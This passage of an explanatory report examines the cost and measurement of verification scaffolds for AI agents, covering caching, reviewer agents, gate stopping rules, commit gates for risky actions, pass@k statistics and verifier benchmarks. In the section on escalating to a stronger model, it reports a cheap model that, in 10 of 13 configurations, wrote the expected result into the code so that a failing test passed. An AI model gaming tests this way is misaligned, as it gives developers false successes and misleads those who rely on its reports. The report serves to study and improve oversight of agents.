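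At Opus 5.5's normal price of $4 per million input tokens, reading the 210,000 tokens in the 20-step example costs $0.84. With caching, the agent stores 20,000 tokens at $5 per million and re-reads 190,000 at $0.20 per million, for a total of about $0.14. Caching lowers the price of re-reading, but the agent still re-reads more tokens at each step. At these rates, re-reading costs more than storing in runs longer than 51 steps, and four times as much at 200 steps.

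In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) measured how caching affected research agents with 10,000-token instructions. The best caching method for each of four models cut costs by 41% to 80% and the wait for the first token of a reply by 6% to 31%. Caching everything sometimes lengthened that wait, by 8.8% with GPT-4o, probably because the provider also spent time storing tool results.

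Even with caching, re-reading the session history can be the largest part of an agent's bill. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Cached history accounted for 59.5% of the cost, new input for 29.2% and output for 11.2%. A typical step read about 119,000 tokens of history and wrote 214. These shares assume cached reading costs a tenth as much as normal reading. Halving the price of cached reading relative to everything else, as Opus 5.5's price list does, would lower its share to about 42%.

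Cached reading's share of the cost also grows during a session. In a $12.93 coding session described in exe.dev's *expensively quadratic*, it made up half the cost by the time the history reached 27,500 tokens and 87% by the end.

Checking an agent's work can lose the discount for cached input. If a test suite runs for ten minutes, a five-minute cache expires before the agent continues. Removing a failed attempt from the history changes the text, so the provider has to process everything after that point again. A second model can't reuse the first model's stored computation. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, 95.7% of input came from the cache, but because of the misses, providers still processed 3.8 times as many tokens as the new text alone required.

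Caching can make voting much cheaper when the prompt is long. Suppose Opus 5.5 reads a 50,000-token lease ten times and writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and answer each time. Without caching, the ten samples cost $2.40. If the first call stores the lease and the other nine read it from the cache, they cost $0.74, about three times the $0.24 for a single answer. The cached lease isn't available until the first reply starts, so the scaffold has to wait until then to send the other nine calls.

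### Where the 1,200-fold figure comes from

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the open-source agent OpenHands on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, using eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model attempted each repair four times. The average repair used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code in one existing dataset, and 3,500 times as many as a one-turn coding problem in another.

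For the first ratio, the study compared repairs with whole conversations of several turns, although Mane describes the ratio as a comparison with a single chat turn. The ratio also doesn't show how much more an agent uses than a chat on the same problem, because the datasets contain different work.

Comparing runs on the same problem is a better way to judge whether extra steps help. The most expensive of a model's four attempts typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest attempt to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive attempts, agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files, which suggests that many of the extra steps produced little new information. The study didn't compare runs with and without an added check, so its results don't measure how much a well-chosen check would help.

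Agents also tend to use more tokens on problems they can't solve. All eight models used more on the 100 repairs that none of them completed than on the 230 that all of them completed. The difference was about 2 million tokens per repair for Kimi-K2 and less than 500,000 for GPT-5. A developer could limit this with a fixed token budget, but the agents are poor at setting one. Their predictions of their own token use were usually too low and had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use.

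### What a reviewer adds to the bill

Review can use more tokens than the work it checks. *Tokenomics* (2026) studied 30 tasks done by ChatDev, a team of agents that simulates a software company, and found that code review used 59.4% of the tokens. Code review in ChatDev includes rewriting the code. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined a system that reviewed and fixed 465 code changes written by agents. Review used about 85% of the tokens, partly because it ran on every change, while fixing ran only when the reviewers had comments.

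*多代理的代價* (jimichanga, 2026) reports a small trial in which Claude Opus 5.5 did ten tasks with a fixed marking scheme, first alone and then with a second copy of the model as a reviewer. The reviewer had no tools, saw only the task and the answer, and could send an answer back for rewriting. The score stayed at 8 out of 10 in all three runs, while the average cost rose from $1.00 to $1.61 and token use rose 2.3-fold.

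The reviewer rejected six answers, all of which met the marking scheme. One was in simplified instead of traditional Chinese, a real fault that the scheme didn't cover. Two others gave a time of day that the reviewer judged to be invented. The first copy had looked up the time with a command, but the reviewer received the final text without a record of that command. The reviewer also accepted both wrong answers in every run because it had no information about which service the user was responsible for or whether the user's team wanted comments on code style.

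Ten tasks with two failures are too few to tell how often a reviewer would help in general, but they do show the danger of saving tokens by giving a reviewer only the finished text. A short record of the commands and their results would have used few extra tokens and might have prevented most of the mistaken rejections.

### When to stop adding checks

One way to compare designs is to divide the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. By this measure, the cost per right answer in the Opus 5.5 trial rose from about $0.12 to $0.20. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) evaluates models by dollars per success, but notes that the measure is risk-neutral and that extreme penalties for errors could justify more computation.

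A stopping rule needs a value for a right answer as well as a price for each check. Let V be that value, c the price of a check, and r(k) the share of returned answers that are right after k checks. The net value per answer is V × r(k) − c × k. The kth check raises it if

V × (r(k) − r(k − 1)) > c.

Han's first example of correlated gates, in which half the first answers are right, shows how this works.

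| Gate | Share of returned answers that are right | Gain in percentage points | Value of the gain at $10 per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 26.9 | $2.69 |
| 2 | 86.7% | 9.8 | $0.98 |
| 3 | 91.3% | 4.6 | $0.46 |
| 4 | 93.8% | 2.5 | $0.25 |
| 5 | 95.3% | 1.5 | $0.15 |

If each gate costs $0.30, the developer should stop at three. If a right answer is worth $100, nine gates are worth paying for, but a developer who assumed the gates were independent would stop too early, at five.

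The gains shrink with each gate here because half the answers were right before the first gate. If only 1% had been right, the second gate would add more than the first, so a series of gates can be worth its cost even when the first gate alone is not.

This version of the rule assumes that the scaffold replaces rejected answers, and it ignores the cost of doing so. If the scaffold withholds them instead, a gate can't increase the number of right answers, and its benefit is the harm it prevents. Let b be the chance that an answer reaching the gate is right, and let t and f be the shares of right and wrong answers that the gate accepts. If delivering a wrong answer costs H and withholding a right one costs V, the gate is worth using when

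(1 − b)(1 − f)H − b(1 − t)V > c.

In the same example, the third gate stops a wrong answer 5% of the time and never stops a right one. It costs $0.30, so it pays for itself if a wrong answer would cost more than $6. If an irreversible action could do $1,000 of damage, a check that stopped one mistake per thousand actions and never blocked a sound one would be worth up to $1 per action.

The price c should include the cost of the user's waiting time. If that time is worth $60 an hour, a 30-second delay costs $0.50, which is more than the gate itself costs in this example. When the work runs unattended overnight, the same delay may cost nothing.

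### Running cheap checks first

When an answer that fails one check skips the rest, the order of the checks affects the cost. Suppose a test costs $0.01 and rejects 30% of answers, while a model review costs $0.30 and rejects 20%. Running the test first costs an average of $0.22 per answer, because only 70% of answers go on to the review. Running the review first costs about $0.31.

Fixed rules can also reduce how much a model has to read. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) describes a code reviewer in which ordinary software selects the files, limits the length of tool results and gives each file a separate context. In its developers' comparison, it used between a fifteenth and a fifth of the tokens Claude Code used. It also scored 1.3 to 2.2 times as high on a measure that rewards finding real problems and penalizes false alarms.

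Tools are usually cheaper than models but not always faster. A simple rule can run in milliseconds, while a full test suite may take many minutes. In the sessions recorded by Zhu and colleagues, only 4% of tool calls took longer than a minute, but those calls took up 85% of the time spent on tools.

### Choosing what to check

A scaffold can save more by reserving expensive checks for steps that are doubtful or hard to undo. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that proposed actions such as restarting jobs, changing access rights and deleting files. The benchmark has 2,880 simulated scenarios, many with out-of-date information. The agents and verifiers were small models with at most 10 billion parameters.

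Without checks, the system took an unsafe action in 44.2% of the test scenarios. One check against the agent's original source lowered this to 33.2%. A majority vote of three such checks cost three times as much and did no better, at 33.3%, because the extra checks read the same out-of-date information.

Zheng and colleagues then built a controller that chose checks according to the age of the data, the state of the other sources and whether the target system could enforce a rule itself. A vote by two models reading the same source had an unsafe action rate of 27.8%. At the same budget, the controller reduced this to 12.7% and safely completed 51.7% of tasks without human help, compared with 40.6% for the vote. The budget was in units that the researchers assigned, not actual money. The controller was much less reliable with some kinds of fault that weren't in its training. With two of these,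 a version designed to keep unsafe actions below 5% reached 16% and 26%.

In a separate test with a real database, the safest option was also one of the fastest. When the database itself checked every condition as it wrote the data, the system took no unsafe actions in 216 trials. Verifiers that ran beforehand couldn't prevent errors when the data changed between the check and the action. Checking rules of this kind took milliseconds, while a vote by two models took a median of 6.1 seconds on a small computer, much of it spent loading the models.

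A scaffold can also skip a reviewer whose message is unlikely to change the answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, measured how confident the receiving agent was before it saw another agent's message, and had it answer alone if its confidence was high enough. They set the threshold so that, with high probability, at most 5% of the skipped messages would have changed the answer. Setting the threshold doesn't require an answer key, only a comparison of the agent's answers with and without the message.

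In a test on 2,000 science questions, a verifier agent raised accuracy by 12.80 percentage points. Skipping the verifier on 39.9% of the questions kept 12.55 of those points, with some labelled examples used to limit the loss. In other settings, skipping written messages saved an average of 319 to 718 milliseconds per question on science tests. The method failed on the GSM8K maths problems because the agent had already worked out a number and restated it confidently whether or not it was right. All these tests used short questions and no tools, so the savings in long agent runs could be quite different.

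Another way to save money is to start with a cheap model and escalate only some tasks to an expensive one. If the cheap model costs s per task, the expensive one costs g, and the scaffold escalates a share e, the average cost per task is s + e × g. For prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, Anthropic charges 80 times as much per token for Fable 5.2 as for Claude Haiku 5.5. If both models used the same number of tokens per task and 30% of tasks were escalated to Fable, the total would be about 31% of the cost of using Fable for everything. The escalated tasks would take longer because the two models would run one after the other.

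The saving is only worthwhile if the scaffold can detect the cheap model's failures. Mane gave a cheap model a task that it should have reported as failing. In 10 of 13 configurations, it instead wrote the expected result into the code so that the test passed. He therefore advises against letting a model approve its own work and recommends sending unresolved reviews to a stronger model instead of repeating them with the same one. He doesn't report how much money his arrangement saves overall.

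### Buying a stronger model or longer reasoning

The money for extra passes could instead pay for a better first answer. For the 50,000-token lease, five cached answers from Opus 5.5 cost $0.49, and one answer of the same length from Fable 5.2 costs $0.48. So the relevant comparison for a developer is one Fable answer against a vote over five Opus answers, rather than one Opus answer against five.

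The stronger model often does better in such comparisons when errors come from a lack of ability. In Bay and Yearick's data on school maths problems, a single answer from Llama-3-70B was right more often than a vote over thousands of samples from Llama-3-8B. Those models date from 2024, and the difference between two current models on a given task may be much smaller.

Price per token alone doesn't determine what a task costs, because models use very different numbers of tokens for the same work. On the repairs that Bai and colleagues studied, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 each used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5. Kimi-K2 used the most tokens and had the lowest accuracy.

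Longer reasoning uses more output tokens and takes more time, but it doesn't require another call. At Opus 5.5's prices, 10,000 more tokens of reasoning cost $0.20, the same as rereading the lease without caching. This is worthwhile when the model has the facts but makes mistakes reasoning from them. The levelling-off that Bai and colleagues found suggests that letting an agent work longer has limits too, although they didn't vary the amount of reasoning directly.

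Developers who already use the strongest model available to them can buy further gains only through longer reasoning or extra passes. For example, Kwok and colleagues raised success on command-line tasks by 3.4 percentage points by using a cheaper judge to choose among five GPT-5.5 attempts at each task. If each success is worth $10, that gain is worth $0.34 per task, so the four extra attempts and the judge must together cost less than that to be worthwhile.

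Sometimes the cheapest improvement is to change the single agent rather than add another pass. jimichanga's earlier changes to the single agent had raised its score from 6 to 8 for less than 3% more money, while adding the reviewer raised the cost by 61% without improving the score. The two remaining failures came from missing facts about the user's job and the team's preferences, which a sentence or two in the prompt could have supplied.

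## How checking scaffolds are measured

Studies usually judge a checking scaffold by how many of its final answers are right. That number doesn't show how many wrong answers reached the user, how many right answers the check made wrong, or how much the check cost. It can also exaggerate the benefit of a check if, for example, the scaffold had more attempts than the system it was compared with, or had access to the answer key.

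### Equal accuracy, unequal systems

Suppose a developer tests two scaffolds on the same 1,000 tasks. Both start from the same first answers, 780 of which are right. The first scaffold has the model revise every answer and delivers all the results. The second runs tests on each answer, repairs some of the failures and withholds most of the failures it doesn't repair.

| | Revise everything | Test, repair and withhold |
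|---|---|---|
| Right first answers spoiled | 60 | 5 |
| Wrong first answers repaired | 80 | 25 |
| Right answers delivered | 800 | 800 |
| Wrong answers delivered | 200 | 20 |
| Yield | 100% | 82% |
| Cost per task | $0.05 | $0.20 |

Both scaffolds give users a right answer on 80% of tasks, but 20% of the answers users get from the revising scaffold are wrong, compared with 2.4% from the testing one. Testing costs $150 more over the 1,000 tasks and gives users 180 fewer wrong answers, so it is the better choice if a wrong answer does at least 83 cents more harm than no answer.

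A developer who saw only the net gain of 20 right answers also wouldn't know that revision had made 60 right answers wrong. If 90% of the first answers had been right, revision with the same harm and recovery rates would have lowered accuracy to 86.7%.

### One success in k tries, or k in k

Researchers who run a system several times on each task use two measures with confusingly similar names. The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is pass@k, and the probability that all k succeed is pass^k. If attempts at a task succeed independently with probability p,

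pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k.

If a system solves a task 80% of the time, its pass@5 is 1 − 0.2^5, or 99.97%, and its pass^5 is 0.8^5, or about 33%.

The right measure depends on how the attempts are used. If a proof checker can pick out the successful attempt, a developer can achieve pass@k. With a less reliable verifier, pass@k is only an upper limit on the success rate from choosing among k attempts. For an unattended agent that handles the same refund request for five customers, pass^5 is the chance that all five get the right result. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) adds that a gap between pass@1 and pass@k shows that a model can produce solutions it doesn't produce consistently.

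Researchers average each measure over all the tasks in a benchmark, so the gap between pass@3 and pass^3 depends on how an agent's successes are spread across the tasks. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), which proposes a portable format for agent evaluations, warns that an agent with a pass@3 of 97% may have a pass^3 of only about 34%. Those are the values for an agent that solves every task 70% of the time. An agent that always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest has the same average accuracy, but its pass@3 and pass^3 are both 70%.

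Both measures need repeated runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the standard estimates consider every possible group of k runs and count the share that contain a success, or that contain only successes:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k)/C(n, k).

These estimates are right on average but can be far off when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026) describes an agent that succeeded in eight of ten runs, and presents its estimated pass^8 of 1/45, or 2.2%, as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is about 17%. The estimate would have been 20% with nine successes and 100% with ten, so ten runs are too few to estimate pass^8 reliably.

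The formula also requires each sample to be a separate attempt at the problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) demonstrates a scoring fault in which the software counts each unit test of a program as a separate attempt. With this fault, a single failed attempt that passed four of its ten tests got a pass@5 of 97.6%.

### Comparisons that flatter the check

A scaffold that makes five model calls has more chances to produce a right answer than one that makes a single call, even if its check is useless. A fair comparison therefore gives both designs the same compute budget and puts the simpler design's budget to sensible use, for instance by taking a vote over several answers, as in the earlier test of multi-agent debate.

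Poor settings can also weaken the baseline. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes how OpenAI researchers changed two settings in the scaffold for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped older actions from the context. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old material instead of cutting it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public tasks from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. If a developer had added a reviewer at the same time, they might have attributed the gain to the reviewer.

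Access to the answer key can produce an even larger false gain. If a scaffold retries a task up to five times, stopping when the key shows that the answer is right, a model that solves the task 80% of the time appears to be right 99.97% of the time, although the scaffold cannot recognise a right answer without the key. That figure is pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts is right, rather than accuracy. Huang and colleagues found this fault in early research on self-correction. Developers can make a milder version of this mistake by trying several thresholds or numbers of rounds on the test questions and reporting only the best result.

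Formatting can also affect measured accuracy. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports that Xin tested answer-marking programs on rewritten versions of correct answers. The share accepted as correct differed by 41.3 percentage points between implementations, and the remaining failures were concentrated in changes to spaces and punctuation. With a strict marking program, a revision step that only tidied the format could therefore seem to improve accuracy.

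It is much easier to test a verifier on errors planted in good work than on a model's natural mistakes, which someone must first find and label. But a verifier that is good at catching planted errors may be poor at catching natural ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers used in training, recommends measuring their errors on the outputs of the model being trained, and repeating the measurement as training changes that model. It also notes that studies rarely describe a verifier in enough detail for others to reproduce its errors.

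*Hard2Verify* (2025) tests whether verifiers can find the wrong steps in leading models' answers to recent, difficult maths problems. People spent over 500 hours labelling the individual steps. Of the 29 verifiers tested, most of the open ones did worse than the closed ones.

### How many tasks and how many runs

A small test can make a weak check look good by luck. *VeriLoop* (2026) describes a system that audits the work of AI research agents, first with fixed rules and then with a second model. The second model found the defects in all seven faulty projects and cleared all nine sound ones. But a reviewer that catches only 65% of defects would find seven out of seven about 5% of the time. The study's 245 audits don't solve this problem because they covered the same 16 projects.

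VeriLoop's results include the effect on sound work, which many studies leave out. If the rules' warnings about numbers could block a project, they would have stopped two of the nine sound projects. In a further test on 21 new scenarios, all 18 completed runs were sound, so the test could measure false alarms but not how many defects the rules would catch.

More runs help only up to a point. If a system attempts each of M tasks n times, the variance of its average score is

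(B + W/n)/M,

where B is the variance in success rates between tasks and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. Suppose a system always solves half of 100 tasks and solves the other half 60% of the time. Its average score has a standard error of 4.0 percentage points with one run per task and 2.3 points with eight. Even with unlimited runs the standard error stays at 2.0 points, and only more tasks can reduce it further.

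Mustahsan and colleagues (cited in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*) separated these two sources of variation on two sets of questions for agents. Their estimates settled after 8 to 16 runs per question. Published tests often use far fewer runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that many papers give only pass@1, too often from a single run, and rarely state how many runs they used.

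Running both designs on the same tasks makes it possible to detect a difference with fewer tasks. Suppose adding a check fixes 9 of 100 tasks and breaks 4, a gain of five points. If the check made no real difference, each of those 13 changes would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 27% of the time. With 90 tasks fixed and 40 broken out of 1,000, the gain is still five points, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

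This calculation is McNemar's test. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues apply it to whether a computer-use agent solves a task on every run. They also compare the number of successes per task with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which can detect partial improvements, such as a rise from two to four successes in five runs.

### The CRED benchmark

Between January and April 2026, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write 1,000 economics papers on the effects of policies such as taxes and subsidies. Checking them all by hand would have cost too much, so the team needed an AI verifier and a way to tell how many errors it would miss. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) describes the benchmark they built to measure this.

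It is based on a codebook called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), which lists the kinds of error that such a paper can contain. For example, a paper might state that it used US Census Bureau data, ran a particular regression and found an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. Each of those statements is either true or false, so a verifier can in principle check it. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott expect to keep revising the codebook, as doctors do with the International Classification of Diseases. The published results use version 0.92.

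The main test uses papers that each contain one planted error from the codebook. Detection recall is the share of those errors that a verifier reports. About eighteen months before the study, the first reasoning models had a recall of around 30%. The best models reached about 83% by February 2026, and OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99% in July.

The lowest price at which a verifier could find half the errors also fell, by about 90-fold in a year, and the lowest price for finding a fifth of them fell more than 400-fold in eight months. Combinations of mostly open-weight models were especially good value. These prices are for recall well below 99%, so they don't show what the most thorough check costs.

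Recall doesn't count false alarms, so Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also measured precision, the share of a verifier's findings that are real errors, by having an expert judge the findings. They did this for Codex 5.5, which had the highest recall when they chose it. But the 99% recall comes from a newer model, which might raise more false alarms.

Verifiers also found a smaller share of the errors in papers that contained two errors. That test covered 18 combinations of model and settings, compared with 80 in the main test, and left out some of the newest models. The verifiers' confidence scores were too poorly calibrated to show which papers could go without human review.

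The drop in recall matters because real papers rarely have only one fault. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott ran an AI verifier on their 1,000 papers and found errors in every paper and severe errors in 842, according to an Economist article quoted in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026). The Economist also had the company Refine check 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals, using several AI models and a brief human review. Refine flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, and found a grave error in one paper in ten. The two checks used different methods, so they don't reliably compare AI and human economists.

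To declare a paper sound, a verifier has to find all its errors. If a paper has ten errors and the verifier has an independent 99% chance of finding each one, it finds all ten about 90% of the time. With a 90% chance per error, it finds all ten only 35% of the time.

### What planted errors leave untested

A planted error may be easier to find than a natural one because it can contradict the rest of the paper. If someone changes a sample size in one table, the text may still give the old number. If an AI author misread the data from the start, it would probably repeat the mistake in every table and paragraph, so there would be no contradiction to find. A benchmark built from a codebook also can't test for kinds of error that the codebook omits.

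Verifiers have done much worse on natural errors, though mostly in studies of older models or other fields. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) tested models on 91 errors in 83 published papers, all of which had led to a correction or retraction. The best model found 21.1% of the errors, with a precision of 6.1%, and repeated runs rarely found the same ones. The true precision may have been higher, because some findings counted as wrong could have been real errors that nobody had recorded. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts examined 316 possible mistakes that a checker based on GPT-5 had flagged in published AI papers, and confirmed 263 of them (83.2%). That study measured precision directly, but the number of mistakes the checker missed is unknown.

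Toda (2026), in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, tested several models on four published theory papers, each containing an error he had helped identify or correct. ChatGPT Pro did best and sometimes constructed a counterexample or a corrected proof, but no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. The sample is very small, and the experiments predate the model that scored 99% on CRED. The AI review panels in Mueller's study also missed many weaknesses that people had raised in conference papers, though some of these were matters of judgment rather than errors.

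Results also vary widely between tests that use planted errors. In November 2025, Xi, Rao and colleagues reported in *FLAWS* that the best model, GPT-5, identified 39.1% of 713 errors planted in scientific papers. Three months later, the best models on CRED found about five in six of the planted errors. Newer models may account for part of that difference, but the papers, errors and scoring rules also differed.

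The choice of model also has a large effect on how many errors are caught. *No. 034* (Torres, 2026) summarises a benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues with 357 planted errors in astrophysics and machine learning papers. Detection rates differed by 50 percentage points among three leading models given the same papers and prompts. A developer therefore can't assume that a cheaper or older verifier will come close to the best published score.

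### Consistency from run to run

An agent can reach the same result by different steps and at different costs. Rabanser and colleagues measure whether an agent uses the same types of action on each run and whether it takes them in the same order, as well as whether the outcome is consistent. They suggest leaving the two measures of action out of an overall score when varied approaches are welcome. To measure how much cost varies, they divide its standard deviation across runs by the mean. If three runs cost $1, $1 and $4, the result is about 0.7. They include only successful runs, so that the cost of failures doesn't distort the figure.

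Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether adding agents makes a system more consistent. They compared four designs on the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench. A single agent worked alone. The team of three had a solver, a tester that could send work back, and a summariser. The team of five added an agent to explore the environment and an approver to make a final assessment, and the team of seven also separated planning from solving and had an agent to refine the result. These are the results with GPT-5-mini, each design having had between three and five runs:

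| Design | Average accuracy | Extra output tokens | Solved in every run, as a share of tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 29.6% | None | 42% |
| Three agents | 34.1% | 100% | 46% |
| Five agents | 34.8% | 140% | 36% |
| Seven agents | 31.5% | 320% | 46% |

Accuracy peaked with five agents. Three agents solved about four more tasks than one, and five solved less than one more than three. With seven agents, an average of 50 tasks per run exceeded the time limit, compared with about three for one agent, so the time limit explains part of the drop in accuracy. The smaller GPT-5-nano solved between 9% and 10.5% of the tasks in every design.

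Sander and colleagues conclude that consistency is the central problem, because every design failed to repeat more than half of its successes. The figures in the last column aren't fully comparable, because the five-agent team ran five times and the single agent three times, and it is harder to succeed in all five runs than in all three. Based on the published percentages, the team solved about 17 tasks in all five runs, and the single agent solved about 16 in all three. The team was therefore probably a little more consistent, although its percentage is lower.

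The study also illustrates the problem of unequal budgets. Over three runs, the single agent solved 38 tasks (43%) at least once, a higher share than any team's average accuracy. A perfect verifier choosing among the three solo attempts would therefore have beaten every team, and three solo attempts use fewer output tokens than one attempt by the team of seven. Sander and colleagues didn't test this setup with a real verifier.

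The testers seem to have done little checking. In the three-agent team, the tester sent nothing back in 72% of the recorded GPT-5-mini runs, even though about two thirds of the team's attempts failed. Sander and colleagues suggest that later agents accept earlier agents' interpretation of the task. They recommend instructing testers to challenge that interpretation, but didn't test whether this helps.

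### What a report should state

Some proposals would make such measurements standard. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends repeated runs and draws most of its measures from Rabanser and colleagues. These measures include success across runs, consistency when a request is reworded, compliance with rules, and how often the system blocks prohibited actions. The paper also recommends measuring how severe errors are and how long an agent takes to return to a safe state.

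It keeps these results separate instead of combining them into one score, so that a high score for consistency can't make up for dangerous errors. It also sets the minimum for each before testing begins, which prevents a developer from lowering the minimums after seeing the results.

For a checking scaffold, a sound report should state:

- the model, the date and the scaffold's settings, including what stays in the context and when the scaffold stops;
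- the number of tasks, the number of runs per task and the uncertainty in the difference between designs;
- yield and the error rate among delivered answers, as well as accuracy;
- harm and recovery rates for any revision step;
- a verifier's false-accept and false-reject rates, measured on answers from the model it will check;
- the calibration of any confidence score and the effective number of votes in any panel;
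- pass^k, with the value of k, if the system will run unattended;
- tokens, money and waiting time, with the result of a simpler design at the same budget;
- any use of the answer key or other information that users won't have;
- whether a figure for error amplification counts wrong final answers or events in the record of a run.
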